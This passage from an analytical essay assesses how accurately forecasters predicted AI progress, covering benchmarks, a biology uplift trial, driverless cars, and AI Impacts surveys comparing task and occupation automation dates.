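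Forecasters can also move a predicted date later before anyone can say that the original forecast was wrong. In the spring of 2023, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was around 2026, and forecasters have since moved it later. A median of 2026 means an even chance of a later date, so a later arrival would not show that the forecast was unreasonable. The question also requires a single system to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game within a limited amount of play. AI could become far more capable in other ways without meeting one of these conditions, perhaps because no company was trying to meet it.

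Whether forecasters were too cautious about biology depends on which outcome is used to judge them. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did so, and Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. But when OpenAI first applied the higher rating in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

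A randomised trial published in February 2026 measured such help directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial doesn't support forecasts of a large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it is compatible with a moderate one. It can't show how much later models would help.

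### Tests, trends and adoption

The table classifies seven of the forecasts by whether they concerned a fixed test, whether forecasters could already see a trend, and whether the outcome depended on people adopting the technology. The forecasts may not justify the conclusion that people underestimate AI on fixed tests and overestimate it in the real world.

| Forecast | Fixed test | Visible trend | Needs adoption | Expected progress was |
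|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yes | No | No | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Yes | Barely | No | Too slow |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly too fast |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Too slow |
| Driverless rides by 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Too fast |
| Time AI saves experienced programmers | No | Barely | No | Too fast |

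The cases mostly fit the pattern, but each group has an exception, and seven cases that people noticed because the forecasts were wrong are a poor sample. The forecasters also differed, since many of the cautious forecasts came from superforecasters and experts recruited for a study, while the optimistic ones about cars came from people who were selling the cars.

Of the four forecasts made with a visible trend, two predicted too little progress and two too much, so having a trend doesn't predict the direction of the error. It may make errors smaller. The AI Digest's respondents had recent scores to extrapolate and came within a few points on FrontierMath. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less data. The tournament is further evidence, since simply continuing the trend beat most people there, although a trend can speed up, as it did on Tier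 4.

The seven rows give little evidence on whether adoption matters separately from the openness of the task, because in six of them the outcome either concerned a fixed test or depended on people adopting AI. In the seventh, METR's trial, the researchers assigned the use of AI, so slow adoption can't explain the lack of time savings. This suggests that the reason lay in the work itself, but it is one experiment on an unusual group. Adoption can also be fast. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it.

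People tolerate more failures on tests than in real-world use, which could explain why AI succeeds at tests sooner. Epoch called Tier 4 saturated although Astra got one problem in 41 wrong, but nobody would ride in a car that crashed on one journey in 41. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. A car that goes 10,000 miles without a serious mistake looks finished in a demonstration but falls far short of that standard. This explanation fits driverless cars well, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for forecasting errors more generally.

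Companies can also train their systems for a test once it becomes well known. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles and games. According to a forum discussion with intenex, he wrote in February 2026 that AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" if the big laboratories targeted it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra: 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that let it reuse more of its earlier reasoning. Whether Chollet's forecast was slightly too cautious or still open depends on whether the higher score counts.

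### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 about when AI would surpass people at work. It asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

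| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or only slightly later. Different people answered the two questions, so most researchers didn't contradict themselves, but their answers as a group were inconsistent, like those of the students who judged different versions of the fault tree.

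Slow adoption by employers doesn't fully explain the gap, since the instructions told researchers to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether anyone would use them. The surveyors do not know the cause, but the order of the questions is one possibility. Before forecasting full automation, the occupation group gave dates for particular jobs, such as lorry driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may give a later date for automating all jobs. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring such a job to mind, and some people may read it as "nearly every task". Under support theory, listing ways to succeed should raise the estimated chance of success, but listing obstacles that machines must all overcome could well lower it.

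Another explanation is that people see more in a job than its tasks, such as earning a client's trust or taking responsibility for a mistake. They would then be answering a different question, and the gap would partly reflect a real difference of opinion about what work involves. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions, in both orders, and asking them to explain any difference.

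People in these surveys also gave later dates when they estimated the probability for a given year than when they named the year for a given probability. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Such a large change after one eventful year, which included the release of ChatGPT, suggests that researchers had no firm basis for the dates they gave in 2022.

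The researchers were too cautious about at least one fixed test. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90.

Misreading the answers can have a similar effect to changing the question. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the expert panel after readers pointed out such an error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Panelists had predicted how the panel would later describe AI progress, but the report treated their answers as the probability of each kind of progress. The two can differ a lot. For example, a panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of her colleagues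 to call it rapid would answer 25% for "rapid", even though she thinks the chance of rapid progress is zero.

### The reasons forecasters give

Forecasters' written explanations might show whether they were too cautious because they could not see how AI would reach a goal, but there is little evidence on this. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from the expert panel and present a qualitative overview of the arguments for fast and slow progress. A count of how often forecasters gave the lack of a known method as a reason would be more useful here.

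In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench was twenty points too low, but only a few dozen people explained their forecasts. Some said the benchmark looked hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. That resembles the no-known-method inference, but a person can think a test is hard without believing that nobody knows how to pass it. Others misjudged how companies would behave, expecting them to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On biological weapons, many doubted that AI could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right on that point.

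The most detailed reasons come from Epoch AI's interviews with Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and Evan Chen, a specialist in Olympiad problems. All of them thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research, so none took the lack of a known method to mean that the goal was unachievable. Their doubts were about obstacles. Chen said that specialised fields offer little material to train on, and Tao said that AI was bad at learning from a failed attempt. Mathematicians publish their best proofs but not their failed attempts, so a model has few examples of how to recover from failure. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years.

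Once someone names an obstacle, other people can look for a way around it. The four mathematicians suggested recording how people correct their mistakes and using proof-checking programs to generate new training data. Epoch AI adds a method they did not mention, which is to reward a model for reasoning that reaches the right answer, so that it learns to find and fix its own errors. OpenAI had already trained its o1 model this way, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning, the general name for such training, among the research behind Astra. Nobody can say how much the mathematicians' forecasts would have changed if someone had pointed out this method.

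Borcherds gave the least detailed reason. He was confident that AI would not overtake human researchers within a year and almost certain that it would within a hundred, so he settled on about ten, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This estimate requires no view about how such an AI would be built. He also recalled strong chess players telling him, twenty or thirty years earlier, that computers would soon stop improving because there were things about chess they would never understand.
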